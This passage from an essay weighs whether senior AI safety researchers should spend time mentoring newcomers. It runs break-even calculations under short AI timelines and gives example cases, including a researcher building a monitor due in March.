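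Automation may also make mentoring more valuable. OpenAI points out that as automation advances, the hardest tasks to automate become the main bottlenecks. If judgment is one of these, training another person to judge agents' work could be worth much more than it was in 2023, because that person could direct several agents and produce more in each year of research. Agents may also take over the parts of mentoring that need the least experience. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

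Whether mentoring gains or loses value therefore depends largely on what the mentor teaches. An hour spent fixing Ines's code is worth less than it used to be, but an hour spent showing her why an agent's impressive plot doesn't support its conclusion may be worth more, especially if she can no longer learn this from years of running experiments herself. But this kind of judgment takes a long time to learn, and nobody has shown that a mentor can teach it quickly to someone who hasn't done much of the work.

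Short timelines make that delay matter more, as they do for a doctorate. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance that within a certain number of years it will be too late for research to help. Ines's extra year of research begins a year after her mentor gives her his 60 hours. If the number is five years, the break-even point rises from 10 to about 12 points. If it is two years, it rises to 17, and if it is one year, to 28. If it is two years and Ines needs four years of further training before she becomes useful, the break-even point rises to 47. Any mentees of her own would come too late to add much.

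A senior researcher's own work can also come too late. If he is working on a theory that nobody could apply before 2032, he can't discount his mentee's hours for delay and still count his own at full value. The case for doing research instead of mentoring is stronger if he is building a monitor that a company will use this spring.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who begins a 12-week fellowship in January 2027 would finish about a year before then. The company may miss its target, and it says the system would work under human supervision. But a mentor who takes the date seriously has a reason to prefer mentees who can contribute within months, such as experienced engineers or people who have already finished a research project.

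### Who should say yes?

Suppose a senior researcher has a list of questions he'll never get to, enjoys talking about other people's experiments, and can keep Thursday afternoons free. He expects a mentee to take 20 hours of his time, and he values each of his hours as much as three of hers. Mentoring is worth his time if it raises the chance of an extra year by only 3.3 percentage points, so he should probably take someone, particularly if she would otherwise work alone.

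The second is the only person on her team who can finish a monitor due in March. She values her hour at 20 of a new researcher's, and past mentees have each taken 60 hours of her time. Her break-even point is 67 points, which hardly any mentor could expect to reach, so she should decline to mentor for now. She could still spend an hour reviewing a newcomer's plan before work starts. At her rate of 20 to 1, that hour would be worthwhile if it had even a one-in-ten chance of saving the newcomer from 12 wasted weeks.

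Many researchers don't know which of the two they resemble, because they have never mentored anyone. They could take one mentee and write down how many hours it takes, including the mornings when a meeting stopped them from getting anything else done. MATS spread its places among mentors in Winter 2023-24 for a similar reason. It reasoned that a new mentor's first fellow might add more than an experienced mentor's eighth fellow.
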